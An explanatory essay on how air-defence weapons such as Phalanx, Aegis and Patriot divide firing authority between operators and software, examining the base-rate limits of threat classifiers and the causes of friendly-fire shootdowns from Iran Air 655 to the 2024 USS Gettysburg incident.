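In a 2017 survey for SIPRI, Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that militaries had used machine learning in weapons only in experiments. They identified two main obstacles: good training data for targeting was scarce, and engineers could not easily tell what a classifier had learned or how it would respond to something very different from its examples. Researchers have since extended learned software beyond identification. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) describes a large language model that assigns weapons to targets. Such a system may cope with a wider range of situations than a fixed formula, but its behaviour is still hard to predict.

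Rules and classifiers fail in different ways. A cheap drone with a radar reflector can return the echo of a much larger aircraft and so satisfy a rule based on echo strength. A camera might reveal the difference, unless the attacker has also copied the aircraft's shape. A rule that relies on IFF can fail when a transponder is damaged, but a classifier that uses only images is unaffected. An unfamiliar object may match none of the rules and remain "unknown", whereas a classifier without that category has to put the object in one of the classes it learned, and may do so with high confidence. Using both helps most when they depend on different evidence.

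Testing can measure how often a classifier is wrong on a particular collection of tracks. If it wrongly flags none of 600 harmless tracks, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of false flags is below 0.5%. That holds only if the test tracks resemble those the classifier will meet in use, and an enemy has every reason to send something that was not in the test. Results also depend on the test conditions. When Pandey and Muniraj simulated their drone defence with perfect sensors, it scored 99.9% on their measure of how well it neutralised attackers, but with imperfect sensors it scored 85.6%.

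### Why the mix of tracks matters

Even an accurate test result does not show how far to trust an alarm. The table shows the results for 100,000 tracks if a classifier catches 99% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others.

| Share of tracks that are hostile | Hostile tracks flagged | Harmless tracks flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | About 500 | 17% |
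| 1 in 100 | 990 | 495 | 67% |
| 1 in 2 | 49,500 | 250 | 99.5% |

The classifier is equally accurate in all three rows. In the first row there are 999 harmless tracks for every hostile one, so mistakenly flagging 1 in 200 harmless tracks produces about five false alarms for each real one. For 99% of its alarms to be right, that error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. To demonstrate that rate in testing, engineers would need to run about 300,000 harmless tracks without a single false alarm.

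Adding a second source of evidence is an easier way to make alarms more reliable. Suppose that no hostile aircraft gives a valid transponder reply, and that 2% of harmless ones also fail to reply. If the system raises an alarm only when the classifier flags an aircraft that has not given a valid reply, the share of correct alarms in the first row rises from 17% to about 91%. This assumes that the two errors are unrelated, but battle damage may cause a harmless aircraft both to lose its transponder and to fly strangely, so that both checks fail together.

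Alarms are more reliable in the bottom row, at 99.5%, because the sky contains more missiles. Each harmless aircraft still has a 0.5% chance of being falsely flagged, so an airliner that strays into a barrage is as likely to be flagged as it was on a quiet day. The same software can be acceptable in a barrage if controllers have cleared the area of other aircraft, and dangerous in airspace that the defenders share with airliners and their own pilots.

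An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, the US Army's missile defence system of the 1970s. The Army designed Safeguard to fight a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace where tracks are more ambiguous. Early studies that Hawley worked on supported the view that the automatic mode was unsuitable against conventional air threats, because its rules could not reliably handle unusual or unclear cases.

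## How firing authority is divided between operator and machine

An army that distrusts a weapon's automatic rules can still use them by limiting when they apply or by requiring a person to act before anything is launched. The easiest way to compare the resulting settings is to ask what happens if the operator does nothing.

| System and setting | What the crew still has to do | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
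| Phalanx, manual | Fire when the gun recommends it | No shot |
| Phalanx, automatic | Nothing | It fires |
| Aegis, manual, Semi-Auto or Auto SM | Give the command to fire | No shot |
| Aegis, Auto-Special, firing key off | Turn the key | No shot |
| Aegis, Auto-Special, firing key on | Nothing | It fires |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Approve the engagement | No shot |
| Patriot, automatic, launchers on standby | Return a launcher to ready | No shot |
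| Patriot, automatic, launchers ready | Nothing | It fires |
| Trophy tank protection, switched on | Nothing | It fires |

Aegis and Patriot each have two automatic rows with opposite results because their crews can hold back the missiles with a control separate from the mode. The mode's name alone therefore does not show whether a person has to act.

### Phalanx

In manual mode, the software still picks out the threat and recommends firing, but the operator fires the gun, according to the U.S. Navy training manual *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000). In automatic mode, the operator can stop an engagement from a panel near the gun or in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs combat.

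The operator has little time to act. The system locks on to a missile at 5 miles and starts firing at 2 miles. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in about 16 seconds if the miles are statute, or 19 seconds if they are nautical. At 850 metres a second, it takes about 6 seconds.

The Navy gave people a larger role in firing on slower targets. The current model has a thermal camera and extra consoles so operators can identify a helicopter or small boat before firing. Watts and Bode report that early versions of this model needed a person to point the gun at small boats.

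### Aegis

Aegis crews write their own if-then rules for automatic fire, which the US Navy calls doctrine statements. According to *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander at the Naval War College, a rule can use a track's range, bearing, height, course and speed, how close it will pass, its identity and IFF reply, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater.

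Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes four settings:

- **Manual.** Sailors work through the engagement themselves and fire.
- **Semi-Auto.** The computer works out part of the firing solution, and a person decides whether to fire.
- **Auto SM.** The computer does more of the work, but a person must still act before the launch.
- **Auto-Special.** The computer fires at any track that meets the rule, unless someone intervenes.

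A crew can combine modes, for example by using Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, so a person still has to approve a shot at a piloted aircraft.

Much of the human judgement is exercised months before a weapon is fired. Before a deployment, the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors write the rules, using intelligence about the weapons they may meet, and the captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew tests whether local traffic would trigger any of the rules, keeping the firing key off so that no voltage can reach the launchers. Only the captain, or an officer on watch authorized by the captain in writing, may activate a rule.

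Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing the Gulf for months with no rules active. Galluch wanted automatic fire ready for saturation attacks, because a watch team of ten or twelve can miss a missile while also fighting small boats and controlling aircraft.

The centre's sailors showed Scharre each setting on a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute, Semi-Auto took less than half as long, and Auto-Special took a few seconds. Even in Auto-Special, the officer turned the key on only when the target appeared and turned it off right after the launch, so a person acted before every shot. But the sailors faced one target at a time, so the demonstration does not show whether a crew could use the key this way against a dozen missiles at once.

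Montgomery reports that the Navy deliberately keeps this human step, partly because operators do not trust the system to fire alone. They do not fully understand how the rules interact, and they know that radar can show false contacts near a coast. Montgomery thinks keeping the step is becoming dangerous, and imagines a destroyer in the South China Sea with its key off, whose crew has less than 5 seconds after the alarm sounds before several Mach 3 missiles hit. In the earlier calculation, the example ship had only 11 seconds to decide how to respond to a missile of that speed.

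### Patriot

A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode fires only if the operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. Hawley criticises the automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, giving the crew few chances to influence an engagement once it has begun.

The Patriot crews of 2003 also had only a handful of modes to choose from, and the rules behind them were years old. Scharre contrasts this with Aegis, where a rule records what the captain wants the ship to do. Patriot's rules recorded what its designers and testers wanted, which the crew might not fully understand. Galluch had also served 18 years before taking command of a destroyer, while the officer who decided to fire in the first Patriot shooting of a friendly aircraft in 2003 was a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh from training.

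After that shooting, commanders added their own safeguard. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. An order to bring launchers to ready now also allowed a battery in automatic mode to fire. When a battalion officer gave that order, intending only to prepare, a battery in automatic mode fired at once and destroyed a US Navy F-18. The officer either did not know the battery's mode or had forgotten it.

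The US Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, then barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place, and warned that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain that approval. The Army also began teaching trainees to query the system for the basis of a track's classification.

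### Iron Dome and Trophy

Iron Dome's commanders decide in advance which areas the battery protects. During an attack, the operators see the rockets' tracks and predicted impact points. Some public accounts say an operator approves each launch, while others say the battery can fire automatically under supervision. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to the UK House of Lords, warns that outsiders generally cannot verify an operator's role in authorising a strike, so the table omits Iron Dome. Under either account, the software has already excluded rockets predicted to land on open ground, and the operator mainly judges the remaining ones.

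Trophy is an Israeli system that protects tanks by firing a burst of metal at an incoming rocket. Its radar tracks the rocket, and its computer fires only if the rocket is going to hit the vehicle. In the U.S. Army interview *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre groups vehicle protection with ship defences as systems that a person switches on, supervises and can switch off. A tank crew has no time to intervene in a shot, so supervising can only mean preventing the next one. The crew's main decision is whether to leave Trophy on when their own infantry are walking beside the tank.

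### Weapons control orders

A weapon's mode determines what it can do without its crew. A weapons control order tells the crew what they are allowed to fire at:

- **Weapons free:** anything they have not identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** only what they have identified as hostile.
- **Weapons hold:** nothing, except in self-defence or on a direct order.

In US practice, the area air defence commander sets the order and may delegate that power to regional commanders. A battery commander can normally apply a stricter order but not a looser one.

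Weapons free and weapons tight differ in how they treat unknown tracks. If a friendly aircraft's transponder fails, a crew may fire at it under weapons free, but not under weapons tight unless something else leads them or the software to label it hostile. How much weapons tight restricts fire therefore depends on the test for "hostile". Because Phalanx identifies threats by their movement, a commander who leaves it in automatic mode under weapons tight is treating a fast approach as proof of hostility.

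Even under weapons hold, a crew is allowed to fire in self-defence, so it can fire by mistake when the system reports a threat that does not exist. In 2003, a Patriot crew acting under this permission shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as a missile aimed at the crew's radar.

### A rule for a busy strait

Imagine a destroyer escorting tankers through a strait, with a hostile coast to the north-east. The captain allows automatic fire for 30 minutes at any airborne track that meets all these conditions:

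- It is within 25 kilometres, on a bearing between 20° and 80°.
- It is flying faster than 250 metres a second and lower than 150 metres.
- Its course will take it within 1 kilometre of the ship.
- It has not given a valid friendly IFF reply.

The ship may fire two interceptors at each track and eight in all.

| Object | Height and speed | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship missile from the north-east | 5 m, 300 m/s | Yes |
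| The same missile from the south | 5 m, 300 m/s | No, outside the sector |
| Missile that will pass 3 km away and hit a tanker | 5 m, 300 m/s | No, passes too far from the ship |
| Slow attack drone | 100 m, 50 m/s | No, too slow |
| Airliner at cruising height | 10,000 m, 240 m/s | No, too high and too slow |
| Airliner just after take-off | 140 m, 85 m/s | No, too slow |
| Helicopter serving an oil platform | 100 m, 70 m/s | No, too slow |
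| Allied fighter flying home, transponder broken | 60 m, 270 m/s | Yes, if heading for the ship |
| Neutral country's fighter on patrol | 60 m, 270 m/s | Yes, if heading for the ship |

The rule leaves out three real weapons, which the crew would have to engage by hand. It also covers two piloted aircraft that the captain does not want to shoot down.

Civilian aircraft are fairly safe from this rule because airliners normally fly slower than 250 knots (about 130 metres a second) below 10,000 feet. An airliner would probably meet the conditions only through a tracking error, for instance if the software swapped its track with that of a missile passing beneath it.

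If the captain lowers the minimum speed to 40 metres a second to catch the drone, the helicopter and the departing airliner also qualify for automatic fire whenever they head for the ship. The IFF condition does not exempt them, because neither carries the military codes. The captain could add a protected corridor around the airport's departure path, but a missile flying down the corridor would also be exempt from automatic fire.

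The 25-kilometre range limit gives the officers 90 seconds to deal with the allied fighter and delays firing at the low missile by only about 3 seconds. By the horizon formula, a radar 20 metres above the water can first detect the fighter about 50 kilometres away. While the fighter flies from there to the limit, the officers can call its pilot or suspend the rule. The missile appears only at 27.6 kilometres and reaches the limit in 9 seconds, but the equipment needs 6 of those seconds to track it anyway.

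The chance that a friendly or neutral aircraft will meet the rule also depends on how long the captain leaves it on. If such aircraft appear at random, on average once every six hours, the chance of at least one appearing is about 8% in 30 minutes and 98% in a day.

### Stopping a shot

Navies used command by veto before computers could launch missiles. Under this practice, subordinates act on their own judgement unless the commander objects. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, traces it to radar, and later to combat computers and guided weapons, which gave commanders more information and less time. A commander can ask a subordinate for reasons, but an automatic weapon may show only a symbol on a screen.

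To stop a particular shot, the operator needs a display that shows which track the system is engaging and a control that works before the launch. After the launch, the operator also needs a radio link to an interceptor that can destroy itself or turn away on command. Bullets can't be stopped this way, and some missiles have no link once they are homing by themselves.

Aegis and Patriot crews can abort a missile in flight. In the Aegis demonstration, the simulated missile disappeared a few seconds after a sailor pressed the button. Suppose the destroyer in the strait fires at the allied fighter from 25 kilometres, with an interceptor that averages 900 metres a second. The interceptor would reach the fighter after about 21 seconds. If an abort takes 3 seconds to work, the crew must press the button within 18 seconds of launch. If the fighter has just turned towards the ship and first qualifies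 as a target at 8 kilometres, they have less than 4 seconds.

The scope of a control also matters. Turning off the Aegis key prevents all further launches, including those at real missiles, but doesn't stop an interceptor already in the air. A crew that doubts one track out of eight needs to cancel only that engagement.

Published descriptions of stop controls can be misleading. Watts and Bode describe the operator of the French Crotale missile system as having a time-limited veto. But the trade description they quote mentions only an option to override the software's choice of sensor, which might not stop a shot.

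A crew that can abort a missile won't do so if it believes the shot is right. After the F-18 was shot down in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not aborted the missile, saying there had been enough evidence to abort. Hawley considers this hindsight, arguing that the crew acted as the Army had trained them to and never knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft.

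### Does starting a weapon amount to controlling it?

The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapons Are Coming, This is How We Get Them Right* (2018) argues that no weapon is truly outside human control, because people program its limits and activate it. It therefore argues for the phrase "human-starts-the-loop". Its examples are Patriot, Aegis in Auto-Special mode and close-in guns. It recommends keeping a human in the loop when there is time, as in drone strikes.

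The article is right that somebody chose the conditions in the strait and that those conditions exclude nearly all the civilian traffic. But it also calls land mines "human-started", because a person sets the trigger weight and chooses where to lay them. A mine can kill long after that person has left and the war has ended. If the term describes both a mine and a 30-minute rule on a crewed destroyer, it cannot show that a person controls either.

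In the article's own examples, people can still intervene after starting the weapon. An Aegis crew can turn off the key, abort a missile or deactivate the rule when a friendly aircraft approaches. In the Army interview, Scharre imagines turning an Aegis ship towards enemy territory, setting it to Auto-Special and sending everyone ashore. A person would have started that weapon too, but Scharre considers the risk vastly different because nobody would be there to switch it off.

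Control at the start also depends on how well the person who activates the weapon understands its rules. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. This fits the Patriot of 2003 better than Aegis, whose crews can rewrite its rules for each region, though they cannot add a missing abort link at sea.

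Besides human activation, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires testing and training that give confidence a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intends. Scharre (2023) notes in an annotated copy that the earlier text required these measures to "ensure" this, while the new one requires only "sufficient confidence". In the strait, the 30-minute limit holds only if the software ends the rule automatically or the captain remembers to switch it off.

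## Friendly and civilian aircraft shot down by mistake

Military inquiries have reconstructed several cases in which air defences shot down an airliner or a friendly aircraft. In most of them, a person decided to fire. The exception is a Patriot battery that launched in automatic mode before anyone approved the shot. Some crews got wrong information from their equipment, while others misread correct information.

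### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian military. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

The ship carried Aegis, which tracked the airliner correctly. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, an account on a website about Iran, compares the data tapes with what sailors reported in the combat information centre. Together with press reports of the official findings, it shows how far the two diverged:

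| | Recorded data | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily | Descending, possibly to attack |
| Speed | Slow, gradually increasing | As fast as a fighter |
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, on a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

Airliners answer Mode III queries, while Mode II is for military aircraft. No recorder picked up a Mode II reply. Another American warship, USS Sides, recorded the same climb and the same Mode III code. Its crew judged the aircraft non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired.

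The airliner was inside a civilian air corridor and 9 miles away when Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch of two missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that investigators faulted Commander Lustig for passing information to Rogers without checking it properly. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the crew had been under severe stress and that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the battle.

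By that explanation, Rogers treated the airliner as an attacker because he had no clear evidence that it was harmless. Threat evaluation software does much the same when it puts unknown tracks on the same list as hostile ones.

Software applying a rule to the recorded data would not have repeated the crew's mistakes. The imaginary destroyer's rule for the strait would have excluded a slow, climbing airliner. But a looser rule can match a harmless aircraft even when the data are correct, as Patriot's did in 2003.

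The United States apologised and offered compensation to the victims' families, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The defence secretary approved the findings and ordered an administrative censure withdrawn, according to a letter in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Crowe also recommended changing the Aegis displays so that a captain could see a track's altitude more easily.

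### The Patriot cases of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries were involved in three cases of fratricide (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces). The best documented is the loss of a British Tornado on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

Before take-off, ground crew checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, and found it working. At some point it developed a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit showed no warning. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF query during the mission.

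On the way home, the Tornado's pilot followed the published heights and speeds and began to descend towards an air base in Kuwait. The descent matched the flight profile that Patriot's software used to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The battery's display marked the aircraft as one, coming straight at the crew. They sent a Mode 4 query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 17,900 feet and killed both men aboard.

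The crew followed their self-defence rules, and they had little information besides the symbol. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They had a minute to decide, far longer than the officer in the earlier ship example had against a fast missile, but the extra time was of little use without more information to check.

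The board of inquiry was more certain about some causes than others:

- A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot.
- If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.
- A wider view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, and this made the accident more likely.

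The last point is weaker if a power failure disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, because the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

The board also criticised the software's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. It wanted much narrower criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. These would have spared more friendly aircraft, at the risk of missing a weapon that intelligence had not predicted.

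After the inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. These changes would help crews learn that their IFF had failed. A procedure for aircraft with a broken IFF already existed, but the Tornado's crew didn't use it because they did not know theirs was broken.

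In another of the three cases, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US F-16 fighter, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Patriot did not fire, but its tracking led the pilot, who believed the battery was an enemy one, to bomb its radar.

In the remaining case, a Patriot battery killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). Patriot had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. When an officer ordered the launchers to ready, the battery, which was in automatic mode, fired at once. The order made the launch possible, but nobody had approved that particular shot.

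The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined all three cases and found three shortfalls. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier training exercises, and the panel could not understand why nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft did not reliably share their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and its operators were trained to trust the software.

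Such procedures suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of the war in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or about 4,500 for each missile. As in the earlier classifier example, harmless tracks far outnumbered hostile ones.

The panel nevertheless called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It recommended fixing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, improving the links between systems, and giving operators more control.

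More operator control might have saved White, because a battery that needed approval would not have fired as soon as its launchers were ready. More control would have done less to protect the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down already had control and decided to fire. That crew needed a working IFF reply or a second source of information.

### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reconstruct the night from the Navy's 152-page investigation. The times are GMT:

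- **Preceding weeks.** The Gettysburg spends only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Its IFF fails intermittently. So does Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share positions and identities.
- **About 5 pm.** American aircraft leave to strike Houthi targets in Yemen.
- **About 6 to 9 pm.** Link 16 is down. The Houthis respond sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship missiles, and commanders reassign some of the strike jets to air defence. The Gettysburg's captain is surprised and calls superiors to object.
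- **Before 11:25 pm.** The ship reduces its radar coverage so that its helicopter can land. The crew believe that all friendly aircraft are back on the carrier. Two returning jets appear as "unknown", and the crew take one for an anti-ship missile.
- **11:25 to 11:26 pm.** The ship fires a missile at each jet. The two people in one jet eject before the missile hits. The other missile passes one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The crew also target a third jet but do not fire.
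- **The next five minutes.** Someone calls "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. The battle watch captain, who could have ordered a ceasefire, gives no such order for almost five minutes.

The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They also found that the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's equipment.

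The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty, so an aircraft's silence looked more suspicious than it was. In the earlier example, 2% of harmless aircraft and all hostile aircraft failed to give a valid reply, so silence multiplied the odds that an aircraft was hostile by 50. If a faulty IFF set misses half of all friendly replies, silence only doubles those odds. A crew unaware of the fault will therefore overestimate the odds by a factor of 25.

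Before the Navy published its findings, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave an unofficial account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Eyer wrote that the ship automatically sends an encrypted IFF query before any launch and blocks the shot if it gets a valid reply. That safeguard fails if the reply never reaches the weapon. Eyer blamed software that held up IFF replies, electronic warfare reports and the position reports that aircraft send over Link 16.

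The Navy's investigation later confirmed problems with the IFF and the position reports. Relying on unnamed informants, Eyer also claimed that one operator had received a valid reply from the jet earlier that night, and that someone on the carrier had announced by radio that it was friendly. If those claims are true, people had information that could have stopped the shot, but it did not reach the captain in time.

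The Navy replaced the captain and began 15 training initiatives. It also found the IFF software problem on other ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Its press summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to insufficient joint training, poor cohesion and sailors' failure to challenge the decision, but does not mention the faulty IFF. Someone who read only the summary would class the case as human error, although the investigation found failures in both the crew and the equipment.

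### Ukraine International 752 and the F-15Es over Kuwait

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iranian investigators attributed the shooting to a human operator, who mistook the airliner for a threat and fired without approval after failing to reach a commander. The crew had moved the unit without realigning it correctly, so it showed the airliner approaching from the wrong direction.

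Less is known about the three American F-15E fighters lost over Kuwait in March 2026, during the US war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six people aboard ejected safely. The statement does not name the weapon or mention automation.

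Press reports suggest that a fighter shot down the US F-15s, although the phrase "air defenses" implies a ground battery. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026), a US official told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the jets. Another source told the Journal that an Iranian drone had killed six American service members at a Kuwaiti port shortly before.

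TWZ noted that the damage to one jet was consistent with an attack from the air, but could not confirm the newspaper's report, which the military publisher Janes called uncorroborated. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, counted all three jets as losses to friendly fire. This establishes which side fired, but not which weapon it used.

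No official finding on the weapon appears to have been published. If the press reports are right, a pilot decided to fire, so the case offers little evidence about automatic ground defences. The present evidence does not justify citing it as a failure of an autonomous weapon.

A similar case followed on 4 December 2026, when an American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz. In a preliminary assessment, CENTCOM blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026). The investigation is still open, and it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16.

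### Comparing the causes

| Case | Machine misclassified the aircraft | People misread the situation | IFF failed | Poor coordination | Time pressure | Who or what fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | No | Yes, misread correct data | No, the crew misreported the reply | Yes, another ship had judged it harmless | Minutes, during a gun battle | Captain |
| Tornado, 2003 | Yes, as an anti-radiation missile | Yes, accepted the label | Yes | Yes, battery nearly isolated | About a minute | Patriot crew |
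| F-16 and Patriot radar, 2003 | Yes, tracked it by mistake | Yes, pilot took the battery for an enemy one | Not established | Yes | Not established | F-16 pilot |
| US F/A-18, 2003 | Yes, as a ballistic missile | Yes, about the battery's mode | Not established | Yes | Yes, a missile seemed to be coming | Software, once launchers were ready |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Not established; bearing wrong after a set-up error | Yes | Not established | Yes, operator could not reach a commander | Yes | Operator |
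| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Showed friendly jets as unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after an attack that evening | Captain |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Not established | Yes, took allies for enemies | Not established | Not established | Attack under way | Reportedly a fighter pilot |

The causes overlap too much to give each a percentage of the blame. In the Tornado case, the software mislabelled the aircraft partly because its IFF was silent, and the crew believed the label partly because they were cut off from everyone else. Whether an investigator calls this a machine error or a human error depends on which cause they emphasise.

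Poor coordination appears in every case except the Kuwaiti one, where the facts are still unclear. Investigators may find it so often partly because they look for it, and because it is easy to see afterwards who could have called whom. Still, in at least two cases someone else had better information. The crew of the Sides had judged the airliner non-hostile, and other units in the carrier group knew that some of the Truman's jets were still in the air. A person who must approve a shot can use such information only if it arrives before they have to decide.

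### Why the cases give no error rate

Comparing the number of mistaken shootdowns that a person approved with the number in which software fired alone does not show that people are the greater danger. The comparison would also need the number of times each arrangement got it right, and there is no reliable public record of that.

Patriot's record in 2003 shows how much the answer depends on what is counted. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft:

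- Counted against the nine ballistic missiles they engaged, two of 11 targets were friendly, or 18%.
- Counted against 41,000 coalition sorties, they shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 flights.
- The Defense Science Board estimated that friendly aircraft could have come under Patriot's observation millions of times, which makes the rate two in a million or less.

All three figures refer to the same two shootings. None is an error rate for automatic fire, because a crew approved one of the shots and the panel's public summary does not list the modes the batteries used against the nine missiles.

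Two events are also too few to give a precise rate. Even if sorties were the right thing to count, and each carried the same independent risk, the 95% confidence interval would run from about one shooting in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700.

Mistakes that people prevented are even harder to count, because they leave no wreckage and rarely lead to an inquiry. The third jet that the Gettysburg targeted is known only because investigators were already studying the other two. A fair count would also include the opposite mistake, when a person rejects a correct warning and a missile gets through.

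Even a complete log of engagements could give a misleading comparison of human and automatic fire, because commanders tend to choose automatic fire for saturation attacks and human approval for ambiguous tracks in busy airspace. If the log showed more mistakes by people, that might be because they had the harder cases. A fair test would give crews and software the same tracks, with the same faults in IFF and communications, and record both the friendly aircraft they shot down and the missiles they let through.

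## What a supervising operator can and cannot catch

An operator who supervises an automatic weapon has to notice an engagement, recognise that it is wrong, and stop it before the shot reaches its target. The software does the routine work that would keep the operator in practice and leaves the operator the rare, ambiguous tracks that are hardest to judge, so supervising may be no easier than doing the whole job by hand.

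### Why watching is hard

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air defence centre, asked researchers how to keep Patriot crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the resulting study, thinks nobody can do this reliably. People cannot concentrate for long when nothing unusual is happening, and a long run of correct results encourages them to skip checks. Hawley gives no measured rate of decline in alertness, so a commander cannot use his account to work out how often to change the watch.

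Operators' skills also fade when they rarely run an engagement themselves. They take longer to notice that something is wrong, and then longer to take over. Simulator sessions are of limited help because it is hard to train for the extreme situations in which operators most need to step in.

Displays often show the software's conclusion but little of the evidence behind it, and the evidence they do show may be hard to use. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes how the USS Vincennes displayed the Iranian airliner's height but not how fast the height was changing. To tell whether the plane was climbing, sailors had to subtract readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle.

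Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, interfaces contribute to it even among highly trained users such as pilots. *Transparent systems, opaque results* lists four things that affect how much people depend on an aid: its reliability, the difficulty of the problem, how well users can see what it is doing and why, and whether it only diagnoses or also recommends an action. An automatic weapon is usually right, works on a hard problem, shows little of its reasoning, and takes action itself instead of only recommending it. We should therefore expect its operators to depend on it heavily.

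### The veto as a sum

A veto works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time from the alert to the last abort point

The alert is the first sign that the system is about to engage a particular track. The last abort point is the last moment when a command can still prevent the hit. Suppose an operator needs 2 seconds to notice the alert, 5 to understand the track, 2 to decide and 1 to press the button, 10 seconds in all. The table applies these times to the Phalanx gun and the imaginary destroyer from earlier sections, and to the Patriot crews of 2003, who, according to Cummings, had 10 seconds to veto the computer's solution.

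| Engagement | Alert to last abort point | Result of a 10-second veto |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, object at 850 m/s | About 6 s | 4 s too late |
| Phalanx, object at 300 m/s | About 16 s | 6 s to spare |
| Patriot, 2003 | 10 s | Nothing to spare |
| Destroyer fires at an allied fighter 25 km away | About 18 s | 8 s to spare |
| Destroyer fires at the same fighter 8 km away | Under 4 s | At least 6 s too late |

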